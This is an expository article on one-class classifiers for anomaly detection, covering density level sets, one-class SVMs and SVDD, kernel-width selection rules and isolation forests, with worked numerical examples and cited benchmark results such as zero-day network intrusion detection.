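# Anomaly detection with one-class classifiers: why tight decision boundaries are hard to learn and evaluate

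## What a one-class classifier must learn

A one-class classifier is a rule, learned from examples of a single class, that accepts or rejects new inputs. The examples are called normal data, where "normal" means that the system should accept them, not that they follow a Gaussian distribution. An input from outside this class is an anomaly. Engineers use one-class classifiers when normal examples are plentiful and abnormal ones are hard to get. For instance, to collect an example of every fault in a machine, an operator would have to break it in every possible way.

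A common application is network security, where an intrusion detection system monitors connections, called flows, and flags suspicious ones for security staff. Its designers can record ordinary traffic in bulk and gather examples of known attacks, but they have no examples of zero-day attacks, which are new when they arrive. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this gap on Lycos2017, a dataset of about 1.79 million flows that covers benign traffic and 13 types of attack. They trained a neural network on benign traffic and 11 of the attack types, leaving out Heartbleed and SQL injection. The neural network almost always gave an attack of a familiar type a more suspicious score than a benign flow. It usually rated Heartbleed as safer than benign traffic, giving it the more suspicious score only about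 7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A one-class monitor trains on benign traffic alone. It must accept ordinary traffic and reject kinds of input for which it has no examples. All attacks are equally new to it, so in principle it can catch a zero-day attack as easily as an old one. However, as Wilkie and colleagues also point out, it will probably flag any harmless kind of traffic that was missing from the training data, because that traffic looks just as unfamiliar as an attack.

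### A boundary with support on one side

Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per measurement. For a network flow, the axes might be its duration and the number of bytes it carried. The accepted region is the set of points that the classifier labels as normal. Two error rates measure how good that region is. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that fall outside it, and the miss rate is the share of anomalies that fall inside.

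An ordinary classifier that separates apples from pears has examples on both sides of its boundary. If the boundary is too far towards the pears, the classifier mislabels some of them, and the error can be detected. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, observe that one-class data lie on only one side of the boundary, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit the data in each direction.

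Two extreme rules illustrate the difficulty. The first draws one huge ball around all the training points. It raises no false alarms but misses nearly every anomaly. The second draws a tiny ball around each training point. It misses almost no anomalies but rejects nearly every new normal input, because new inputs are rarely exact copies of old ones. Both rules classify the training data perfectly. Testing on fresh normal data would quickly expose the problem with the tiny balls, but the huge ball would pass however much normal data was used, because it makes errors only on anomalies.

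So a low false alarm rate is not enough as a training goal: a classifier can reach zero by accepting the whole space. Tax and Duin add volume as a stand-in for the missing anomalies. If anomalies are spread evenly over the part of the space that matters, the miss rate equals the fraction of that space that the accepted region fills. Making the region smaller then reduces misses directly. (The same assumption allows a programmer to treat the problem as ordinary classification of normal data against uniform noise.)

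Most methods compute an anomaly score for each input, higher for more abnormal ones, and flag inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold shrinks the accepted region, which raises the false alarm rate and reduces misses. In practice, security staff would choose a false alarm rate they have the resources to handle and set the threshold using benign traffic held back from training. That threshold also determines the miss rate, but they cannot estimate it from normal data.

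### The smallest region that holds most normal data

Suppose that normal data follow a probability density p(x), which is high where normal inputs are common and low where they are rare. Choose a share α of normal inputs to sacrifice as false alarms. The density level set C_α is the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the normal data, and it consists of all the points where the density exceeds some threshold τ:

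C_α = { x : p(x) > τ }, with τ chosen so that C_α holds a share 1 − α.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the objective of anomaly detection as estimating this set. Statisticians call the smallest region that contains a given share of the data a minimum-volume set, a notion that *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) traces to papers by Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and Polonik in 1997. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) lists level-set learning, anomaly detection and support estimation among the names for the same problem.

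The smallest region and the high-density region coincide because an accepted region that includes a sparse patch and leaves out a crowded one can be made smaller. Replacing the sparse patch with a smaller piece of the crowded one keeps the same share of normal data in less volume. Such swaps remain possible until every point inside has a higher density than every point outside. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) states the result for distributions with a bounded density. The result also requires that the density have no flat stretch at the threshold. If normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any subset with a total length of 0.95 holds 95% of them, so there is no single best region.

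The one-dimensional standard Gaussian can be worked by hand. Its density, p(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π), falls off equally on both sides of zero, so every level set is an interval centred on zero. With α = 0.05, each tail must hold 2.5% of the data, so the interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and the density at its ends is about 0.058. The negative logarithm of the density, s(x) = x²/2 + 0.919, can serve as the anomaly score, which gives a threshold of 2.84. An input at 1 scores 1.42 and is classified as normal, while an input at 2.5 scores 4.04 and is classified as an anomaly.

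The table compares this interval with other accepted regions for the same Gaussian data. The miss rates hold if anomalies are spread evenly between −10 and 10.

| Accepted region | Length | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.96 to 1.96 (level set) | 3.92 | 5% | 19.6% |
| −1.75 to 2.33 | 4.08 | 5% | 20.4% |
| −3 to 3 | 6 | 0.3% | 30% |
| everything below 1.645 | infinite | 5% | 58.2% |
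| the whole line | infinite | 0% | 100% |

Three of these regions have the same false alarm rate, so a test on normal data could not distinguish them, but one misses about three times as many anomalies as the level set does.

The level set is the best choice here only because the anomalies are spread evenly. If they all fell between −0.5 and 0.5, it would accept them all. Ruff and colleagues describe the even spread as a default when nothing is known about anomalies, and note that a more informed assumption can improve detection if it is accurate. The approach also depends on what they call the concentration assumption, which is that most normal data fit in a small, bounded region. The full range of the data need not be bounded. Gaussian data can take any value, but 95% of them lie within the interval above.

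An obvious way to find a level set is to estimate the density everywhere and threshold it at τ. According to Ruff and colleagues, this approach generally needs the most data, because it estimates every level set when the user needs only one. This data requirement has motivated methods that learn a single boundary directly, such as the one-class support vector machine (SVM).

### Closed, open and tight

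It is easy to confuse a closed accepted region with a tight one. A region is closed if it is bounded in every direction, and open if it extends to infinity in at least one. A region is tight if it contains most normal data and little else. In the table above, the interval from −3 to 3 is closed but rather loose, and the region below 1.645 is open.

A closed region can look tight in high dimensions and still be very loose. If normal data fill a cube and the accepted region is a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions, as Tax and Duin calculate. In 100 dimensions, the same arithmetic gives a factor of almost 14,000. A region can also be loose because its shape doesn't match the data. Tax and Duin fit boundaries to a banana-shaped cloud of points, and at one extreme of their settings the boundary is a sphere, which also encloses the empty space inside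 the curve.

An open region is a different kind of failure, because it leaves unlimited room for anomalies. If the anomalies in the Gaussian example were spread between −1,000 and 1,000 instead of −10 and 10, the level set would miss only 0.2% of them, while the region below 1.645 would still miss half. A level set with a positive threshold τ has volume at most 1/τ, because the density is above τ throughout the set and the total probability is 1. A half-line has infinite length, so it cannot be such a set.

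More normal data can help tighten a loose boundary by showing more precisely where the normal region ends, but they can't help a classifier whose possible boundaries are all open. For example, a rule that accepts everything below some value stays open whatever value is chosen. In *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023) explicitly link closed regions to level sets, and call the region where a classifier would wrongly accept an anomaly "open space risk". They also note that the standard building blocks of neural networks respond across an entire half of the input space, so it is not obvious that a network's accepted region will be closed.

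### Early work

The idea of a one-class classifier predates the term. In 1975, remote-sensing researchers wanted to identify wheat in satellite data for the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment. The usual classifier needed labelled samples of wheat and of every crop that might be confused with it. The researchers proposed a "single-class classifier" that needed labels only for wheat, although one version also used unlabelled samples of the whole mixture.

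Neural network researchers later ran into the problem of open boundaries. Moya's *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification* describes an earlier network that could recognise the vehicles it had trained on from new angles but could not reject other objects. A network with second-order inputs, which include products of pairs of pixel values, did better. Moya's *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (1993) explained that many networks fail at this task because their decision boundaries are open. Moya and Hush's *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification* (1996) introduced a network whose boundaries are always closed ellipsoids. Training reduced the size of the ellipsoids along with the classification error, so the network needed no examples from outside the target class. Several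 methods are still based on this combination of a closed shape and a penalty on size.

### Anomaly, novelty and out-of-distribution detection

Terminology varies between fields. Some authors reserve "anomaly" for an input from a different source, "outlier" for a rare input from the normal source, and "novelty" for an input from a normal source that has changed. In Ruff and colleagues' example, cats are normal, so a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. The researchers still use the three words interchangeably because the detection methods are essentially the same.

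Out-of-distribution detection usually starts with a classifier that sorts inputs into several known classes, and adds the ability to recognise an input that belongs to none of them. Open-set recognition is closely related. In *One-Class Classification*, Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) regard one-class classification as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class.

Perera and colleagues treat outlier detection, in which the training data are an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal inputs, as a separate problem whose solutions do not carry over directly to one-class classification. Ruff and colleagues see little difference for modelling purposes, since in practice one can rarely be certain that training data are entirely normal. The distinction probably matters most when the training data contain many anomalies, because a boundary that encloses undetected anomalies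 will accept more like them.

### AUC and AUPR

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The most common measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

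The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. When anomalies are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the positive class's share of the test set. If 1% of the inputs are anomalies, that is 0.01 when anomalies are the positive class but 0.99 when the normal class is. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which class is positive.

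Wilkie and colleagues report results for several detectors that train only on benign traffic. They give each detector's AUC and its false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of an attack type. The detectors include a one-class SVM, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD. An isolation forest scores inputs by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each input, and the reconstruction error is the score. Deep SVDD is a neural network that maps normal data into a small sphere. The figures below are averages over attack types.

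| Detector | AUC, 11 attack types | AUC, Heartbleed and SQL injection | False alarms, 11 attack types | False alarms, Heartbleed and SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.87 | 25% | 18% |
| Isolation forest | 0.77 | 0.84 | 59% | 38% |
| Autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.84 | 21% | 18% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.74 | 0.85 | 62% | 35% |

All 13 attack types were new to these detectors, so the difference between the columns reflects the attacks themselves. Averaging over only two types also hides large differences, since the one-class SVM has an AUC of 0.99 for Heartbleed and 0.75 for SQL injection. The false alarm rates are far too high for practical use. At 25%, half a million benign flows would produce about 125,000 false alarms. Wilkie and colleagues' own method, which uses known attacks in training as a contrast to benign traffic, reached an AUC of 0.997 on the two attack types left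 out of training, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

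## One-class SVMs and enclosing spheres

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the one-class SVM in a 1999 Microsoft Research report, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted to find a simple region such that a new normal input would fall outside it with probability at most ν (nu), a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

An ordinary SVM separates two labelled classes with a flat boundary that has the widest possible margin. A one-class SVM has no second class, so it uses the origin in its place. It maps the data into a new space and places a flat boundary as far from the origin as possible, with most of the data beyond it.

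### Separating the data from the origin

The mapping relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Most users choose the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c)

It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant c sets the kernel width, which is roughly the distance over which two inputs count as similar. (Some authors write c as 2s² and call s the bandwidth.)

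A kernel of this kind has a map Φ into a space with many more dimensions, where k(x, y) is the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(y)⟩. The algorithm needs only inner products, so it never has to compute Φ. Because k(x, x) = 1, every mapped input has length 1. Normal inputs and anomalies therefore both land on the surface of a sphere, as *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things* (2021) explains. Similar inputs land close together, so normal data occupy a patch of the sphere, and a flat boundary can cut off a cap containing that patch.

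The boundary is the set of points where ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ = ρ. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and the boundary's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Given n training points, the one-class SVM finds w and ρ by solving what is known as the primal problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i − ρ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i

The slack ξ_i measures how far training point i falls short of the boundary, and it is zero if the point is accepted. A point with positive slack is a training outlier and adds ξ_i/(νn) to the objective. The other two terms push the boundary away from the origin, which makes the cap smaller, just as the penalty on size keeps Moya and Hush's ellipsoids small.

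To solve this problem, attach a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to each constraint on w and a multiplier β_i ≥ 0 to each constraint ξ_i ≥ 0, and set the derivatives of the resulting Lagrangian to zero. The derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξ_i give, in that order:

w = Σ α_i Φ(x_i)

Σ α_i = 1

α_i + β_i = 1/(νn)

The last condition means that no α_i can exceed 1/(νn). Substituting all three back removes w, ρ and the slacks, and leaves the dual problem, which contains only the weights α_i:

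minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ α_i = 1

The double sum is the squared length of w, so the dual finds the weighted average of the mapped data that lies closest to the origin. It is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The trained classifier accepts an input x when

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ

is zero or more. The first term is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training data, and ρ is the sum needed for acceptance. Training points with α_i > 0 are called support vectors, and the program can discard the rest. A support vector whose weight is below the maximum lies exactly on the boundary, so its own kernel sum gives ρ. Since f is higher for more normal inputs, the anomaly score is −f(x).

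### What ν guarantees

Suppose there are 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05. No weight can then exceed 1/50. A training outlier has positive slack, so its β_i is zero and its weight is the maximum, 1/50. Since the weights sum to 1, there can be at most 50 outliers. At least 50 support vectors are needed to reach that sum, because none can have a weight above 1/50. In general, ν is an upper bound on the share of training outliers and a lower bound on the share of support vectors.

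The first bound applies only to the training data, so it does not limit the false alarm rate on new data. If the kernel is extremely narrow, each training point is similar only to itself. The dual then gives every point a weight of 1/n, ρ is also 1/n, and the accepted region shrinks to the training points. There are no training outliers and every point is a support vector, so both bounds hold for any ν, yet the classifier rejects almost every new normal input. This is the rule from the previous section that places a tiny ball around each training point.

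Neither bound limits the miss rate, because ν does not fix how much space the accepted region covers.

### The smallest sphere

Tax and Duin took a different route with support vector data description (SVDD), which looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the data. Its centre a and radius R solve this problem, which Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017) set out in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*:

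minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i

The sphere is soft, because a distant training point may stay outside at a cost. The same steps as before show that the centre is a weighted average of the data, a = Σ α_i x_i. They also give a dual problem with the same constraints on the weights:

maximise Σ α_i k(x_i, x_i) − Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

With a Gaussian kernel, k(x_i, x_i) is always 1, so the first sum is Σ α_i, which is also 1. Only the double sum can change, and because it is subtracted, maximising the objective means minimising the double sum. This minimisation is the dual of the one-class SVM, so the two methods find the same weights.

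They also accept the same inputs. The squared distance from a mapped input to the centre is 1 − 2 Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + ‖a‖². The input lies inside the sphere when this is at most R², or equivalently when

Σ α_i k(x_i, x) ≥ (1 + ‖a‖² − R²)/2

The right-hand side equals ρ because both boundaries pass through the same support vectors. The flat boundary of the one-class SVM and the sphere of SVDD cut the same cap from the unit sphere on which all the mapped inputs lie.

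### Closed and open regions

A Gaussian kernel makes the accepted region closed. The kernel sum is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed exp(−d²/c), where d is the distance from the input to the nearest support vector. As the input moves away in any direction, this limit falls to zero, while ρ stays fixed at some positive value. Every accepted input must therefore satisfy

d ≤ √(c ln(1/ρ))

A linear kernel, which is the plain inner product ⟨x, y⟩, does not have this property. The kernel sum becomes ⟨w, x⟩, which grows without limit in the direction of w, so the accepted region is a half-space. The position of the origin determines which half. For example, a linear one-class SVM trained on two temperatures, −1 °C and −3 °C, with ν low enough to rule out outliers, accepts everything at or below −1 °C. Trained on the same readings in kelvin, 272.15 and 270.15, it accepts everything at or above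 −3 °C. SVDD with a linear kernel finds an ordinary sphere in the input space, so it would accept the range from −3 °C to −1 °C in either unit.

The choice of kernel makes a large difference. In *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026) tested one-class SVMs on 27 datasets, each with a large class and a small one. When the small class was treated as normal, the average AUC was 0.76 with a Gaussian kernel and 0.68 with a linear one. When the large class was treated as normal, the averages were 0.61 and 0.47, so the linear kernel did worse on average than random guessing.

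### Two points, two boundaries

A closed region can still be too tight or too loose, and with a Gaussian kernel this depends heavily on the width. Take two training points at 0 and 2, with ν = 0.5. No weight can exceed 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and by symmetry each weight is 1/2. Both points lie on the boundary, so ρ is the kernel sum at either of them:

ρ = (1 + exp(−4/c))/2

The midpoint is at a distance of 1 from both training points, so its kernel sum is exp(−1/c).

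| c | Kernel sum at the midpoint | ρ | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.509 | 0 to 0.09 and 1.91 to 2 |
| 8 | 0.882 | 0.803 | 0 to 2 |

With c = 1, the classifier rejects the midpoint and accepts only a narrow interval beside each training point. Once c reaches about 1.64, it accepts the whole interval from 0 to 2, and larger values such as c = 8 give the same result.

Both classifiers have the same ν, the same support vectors and no training outliers. A reading of 1 is almost certainly normal if the inputs are temperatures, but it is a fault if they are the positions of a switch that should never stop halfway. The two training points fit either description, so nobody can tell from the normal data alone which boundary is right.

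### Choosing the kernel width

Unlimited data would remove this ambiguity for anyone who accepts the density level set as the target. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved that the one-class SVM is a consistent estimator of density level sets, so its accepted region approaches the right set as the sample grows. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) describes the practical recipe of setting ν to the share of normal data that the user is willing to reject. It also warns that the learned function approximates the density only in its tail, near the boundary, and can be very inaccurate elsewhere. A high kernel sum deep inside the region therefore doesn't reliably show that an input is especially typical.

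The proof by Vert and Vert assumes that the kernel width shrinks to zero as the number of training points goes to infinity, so a user with 500 points cannot use it to choose a width. Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016), in *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description*, showed how much the width matters by training SVDD on 267 points in the shape of a banana. At a width of s = 0.1, every point was a support vector and the boundary was very wiggly. From s = 4 upwards, the support vectors followed the outer curve of the banana, so the boundary no longer traced its inner edge. Above s = 5, only three support vectors remained.

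Several rules pick a width from normal data alone. One common rule sets √c to the median distance between training points. The Python library scikit-learn by default sets c to the number of features multiplied by the variance of the data. The mean criterion of Chaudhuri and colleagues starts from the failure at very narrow widths, where the matrix of kernel values between training points approaches the identity matrix and every point becomes a support vector. Requiring the matrix to differ from the identity by a small tolerance δ leads to

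c = 2D̄²/ln((n − 1)/δ²)

where D̄² is the average squared distance between pairs of training points. They found that δ = √2 × 10⁻⁶ works in most cases. A program can compute D̄² from the variance of each feature in a single pass over the data, so the rule is very fast.

The rules disagree about the two points at 0 and 2:

| Rule | c | Kernel sum at the midpoint | ρ | Decision on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
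| Mean criterion | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.50 | reject |
| scikit-learn default | 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | reject |
| Median distance | 4 | 0.78 | 0.68 | accept |

The rules also give different results on samples more realistic than two points. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared them on two-dimensional data, where a plot shows whether the boundary fits. The median distance performed poorly on every shape they tried. The mean criterion did well on banana-shaped and star-shaped data, but on data with four clusters it merged two that lay close together. The peak criterion of Kakde and colleagues separated all four, but it requires solving the SVDD problem again for every width on a grid.

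They also drew 600 points from inside each of many random polygons and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Because they knew the true shape, they could find the best possible width for comparison. The mean criterion achieved at least 80% of the best score, and usually more than 90%. This test favours the mean criterion because the data fill a compact shape evenly.

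On a simulated chemical plant with 41 variables and 20 types of fault, the three automatic rules in the comparison scored between 0.135 and 0.16. Even the best width, chosen using labelled faults, scored only 0.19, so better tuning would have helped little. *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2018) proposes another rule, which its developers have used on datasets of two million observations, but they still call choosing a width without labels "an extremely difficult problem". A user can also tune the width against artificial outliers, as Tax and Duin do, but the result depends on how those outliers are generated.

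### A second plane

The one-class SVM accepts every input whose kernel sum is above ρ. Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues argue in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* that anomalies can also have unusually high sums. Their version adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts an input only if its sum lies between a lower threshold ρ₁ and an upper threshold ρ₂. The training problem remains convex, and each boundary has its own support vectors.

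With a linear kernel, the accepted region changes from a half-space to a slab. This closes it in one dimension, but with two or more features the slab still extends infinitely along the planes. With a Gaussian kernel, the region was already closed, and the upper threshold can cut a hole in it. In the two-point example with c = 8, the midpoint has a higher kernel sum than either training point, so an upper threshold just above the training points' sums would reject the midpoint.

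Fragoso and colleagues tested the slab on 16 measurements of printed capital letters, training on one letter at a time and treating the other 25 as anomalies. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a Gaussian kernel, the median over the 26 letters was 0.39 for the slab, 0.11 for SVDD and 0.07 for the ordinary one-class SVM. SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent with this kernel when their settings match, so the gap between them must come from the tuning or the software. That gap gives a rough idea of how much such details matter, and the slab's advantage is much larger. With a linear kernel, the slab scored 0.14 and the one-class SVM scored 0.02.

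### Large samples and many dimensions

The dual problem involves the similarity, or kernel value, of every pair of training points. For 86,672 points, that is about 7.5 billion values, which would take up 60 gigabytes if stored all at once. Hayashi and colleagues give the training time as proportional to the cube of the number of training points, so ten times as much data could take a thousand times as long.

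The trained classifier is also slow to use, because it must compare each new input with every support vector. The ν-property sets a minimum number of comparisons. With scikit-learn's default of ν = 0.5, at least half of the training points become support vectors. The default classifier that Hayashi and colleagues trained on a protein dataset took up 25 megabytes, about half the size of the training data. *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things* describes the resulting trade-off, in which more training data raises the AUC but also increases the memory and time needed for each decision.

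High-dimensional data cause a different problem, because the Gaussian kernel combines all the features into a single distance. Suppose each feature of the normal data is an independent standard Gaussian, and an anomaly shifts one feature by four standard deviations. The shift adds about 16 to the input's average squared distance from the training data. With 10 features, that average is about 20 for a normal input, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between inputs, so the anomaly stands out. With 1,000 features, the average is about 2,000 and the standard deviation is 45, so the same shift is small compared with the ordinary variation. Changing the kernel's width cannot fix this, because the width only rescales the distances.

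Users have therefore usually had to select or design good features first. Im, Oh and Park (2026), in *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification*, list this need, computing time and memory as the limitations that motivated Deep SVDD, in which a neural network learns the features.

### Recent refinements

Hayashi and colleagues tried to avoid the optimisation. A one-class SVM trained on a single point has nothing to optimise because its only weight must be 1, and it scores a new point by its similarity to the training point. They combined many such models by adding their scores or taking the highest. Adding the scores of all the one-point models is equivalent to kernel density estimation, which places a Gaussian bump on every training point and adds the bumps together. To save time, they kept only the 200 or 1,000 training points least similar to the average,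 reasoning that support vectors are the most abnormal training points.

The average AUC over the 27 datasets hardly changed. With the small class as normal, it was 0.76 for the ordinary one-class SVM and 0.77 for 1,000 one-point models combined by taking the highest score. With the large class as normal, both averaged 0.61. Individual datasets changed far more, however. On one dataset of handwritten digits, with the large class as normal, the AUC rose from 0.22 to 0.91, while on the protein data it fell sharply. The protein data were also the largest set in the speed test, which makes a direct comparison possible:

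| Method, protein data | Training and testing time | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, Gaussian kernel | 10 min 28 s | 0.86 |
| One-class SVM, linear kernel, fast optimiser | 0.2 s | 0.18 |
| One-class SVM, Nyström approximation | 1.1 s | 0.86 |
| 200 one-point models, summed | 1.7 s | 0.68 |
| 1,000 one-point models, summed | 7.4 s | 0.64 |
| 1,000 one-point models, highest score | 7.6 s | 0.69 |

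The Nyström approximation, an older technique that estimates the kernel matrix from a small sample of the data, was faster and more accurate here than the new method. Keeping only the most unusual training points probably hurts when typical inputs are far from all of those points. The linear classifier was the fastest, but it did far worse than guessing.

Another refinement uses several spheres when the normal data form several clusters. If normal values lie between −1 and 1 or between 9 and 11, the smallest interval that holds them all runs from −1 to 11, a length of 12, although the data occupy only 4. In *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description*, Blanco, Espejo and colleagues (2025) fit a chosen number of spheres at once. They minimise the sum of the squared radii plus a penalty C for each unit by which a training point falls outside its assigned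 sphere. In the example, using two spheres instead of one reduces the sum of squared radii from 36 to 2.

Earlier multisphere methods combined clustering with SVDD heuristically. Blanco and colleagues instead assign points and fit spheres in a single optimisation problem, which they solve exactly, and they report better accuracy and robustness than with an existing heuristic. They also derive a kernel version. The user still has to choose the number of spheres, and the penalty weight C affects which clusters get a sphere with a nonzero radius. Increasing a sphere's squared radius by one unit adds one unit to the objective and reduces the penalty term by at most C for each point assigned to the sphere, so a sphere with fewer than 1/C points shrinks to a single point. With C = 0.1, a real cluster of eight normal inputs would get a sphere of radius zero.

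Labelled anomalies, where they exist, can provide the evidence missing from normal data. In *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2026) train a sphere that must keep normal images inside and known anomalies outside, with the widest possible gap between them. Training alternates between fitting the sphere to the current features and adjusting a neural network so that its features separate the two groups better. They report consistent improvements over their baseline on several image benchmarks. In the two-point example, a single labelled anomaly at 1 would rule out c = 8.

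## Isolation forests and nearest-neighbour scores

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed scoring an input by how few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. This method needs no pairwise comparisons, whereas training a one-class SVM involves the similarity of every pair of training points.

### Random cuts

An isolation forest consists of many trees. To build a tree, the program draws a random subsample of the training data and repeats three steps:

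1. Pick one feature at random.
2. Pick a random cut value between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the current group of points.
3. Split the group at the cut, and return to step 1 with each half.

Splitting stops when a group contains a single point or the tree reaches a depth limit. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) gives the usual settings as 100 trees and 256 points per tree, for which the depth limit is eight cuts.

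To score an input x, the program sends it down every tree and counts the cuts along its path, h(x). If the path ends in a group of m unseparated points, the program adds c(m), an estimate of how many more cuts they would need. An outlying point usually has a short path, because a random cut is likely to land in the wide gap beside it. The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

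where E[h(x)] is the average path length over the trees, n is the number of points per tree, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The constant c(n) represents a typical path length. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(256) is about 12.24 − 1.99 = 10.25. An input with an average path of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.25), or about 0.71. An average path of 10.25 gives 0.5, and an average path of 15 gives 0.36.

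### Inputs outside the training data

Every cut lies between two training values, which limits what the forest can learn about the space outside the data. The effect is easiest to see with a single feature. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length of each training point x_1 < … < x_n, for trees that use all the points and have no depth limit:

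E[h(x_i)] = Σ_{j=2..i} (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_i − x_{j−1}) + Σ_{j=i+1..n} (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_j − x_i)

Each term is the gap between two neighbouring points divided by the distance from x_i to the far end of that gap. Suppose the normal data are −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11. For the point at −1, the terms are 1, 1/2, 8/10, 1/11 and 1/12, so its expected path length is 2.47. The expected path lengths for the points at 0 and 1 are 3.08 and 2.71. By symmetry, the points at 11, 10 and 9 have the same values as those at −1, 0 and 1.

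Zheng and colleagues also proved that the expected path length stays constant beyond the largest training point and changes linearly between neighbouring training points. An input of 1,000 therefore has the same expected path length as the training point at 11, which is 2.47. An input of 5, in the middle of the gap, has the same expected path length as the training points at 1 and 9, which is 2.71.

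With one feature, therefore, no input can score higher than the highest-scoring training point, so any threshold that accepts all the training data accepts every input. A threshold low enough to reject the input 5 also rejects four of the six training points.

With several features, an input can share a leaf with a different extreme training point in each tree, so it can score higher than any of those points. However, the score levels off along each axis. Once an input exceeds the training maximum of feature 1, increasing that feature further doesn't change the input's path in any tree, because every cut on the feature lies below the maximum. If the classifier accepts this input, it also accepts every input with a larger value of feature 1 and the same values of the other features.

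Whether an isolation forest accepts an input with one extreme feature depends on the input's other features. Suppose the training data form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. An input at (1,000, 0) has a typical second feature, so cuts on that feature tend to leave it with many training points, and its path is fairly long. An input at (1,000, 1,000) is extreme in both features and has a shorter path. A threshold between their scores rejects the far corners but accepts unbounded strips along the axes. A lower threshold can make the accepted region bounded, but it must also reject the training points with the largest and smallest value of each feature, because each has the same score as inputs that are more extreme in that feature and otherwise identical.

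Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, mapped the scores of a standard isolation forest and found strips of low anomaly scores parallel to the axes. With one cluster at (0, 10) and another at (10, 0), the strips crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10) and created "ghost" clusters, where scores were low even though there were no data. When the data followed a sine wave, the forest scored them as one rectangular block, so an anomaly between two crests would get a low score.

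### Slanted cuts and other variants

Hariri and colleagues' extended isolation forest makes cuts at random angles. For each cut, it draws a random direction v and a random point p within the range of the current group, then splits the group by whether (x − p)·v is positive for each point x. Hariri and colleagues trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 normal points, then scored those points along with 200 anomalies. Slanted cuts raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.999 for a single cluster, from 0.87 to 0.999 for two clusters, and from 0.81 to 0.92 for the sine wave. On real data the AUC rose less, from 0.71 to 0.78 on satellite images and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data.

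Slanted cuts remove the strips, but the score still levels off. A forest has a finite number of cuts, so an input moving away in a straight line eventually passes the last one, and its score stays constant after that. Around a single round cluster, this final score is roughly the same in every direction. A threshold below it closes the accepted region on all sides, while a threshold above it accepts almost the whole space. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes some cut directions more likely than others, so a user can make the forest more sensitive to unusual values of a chosen feature.

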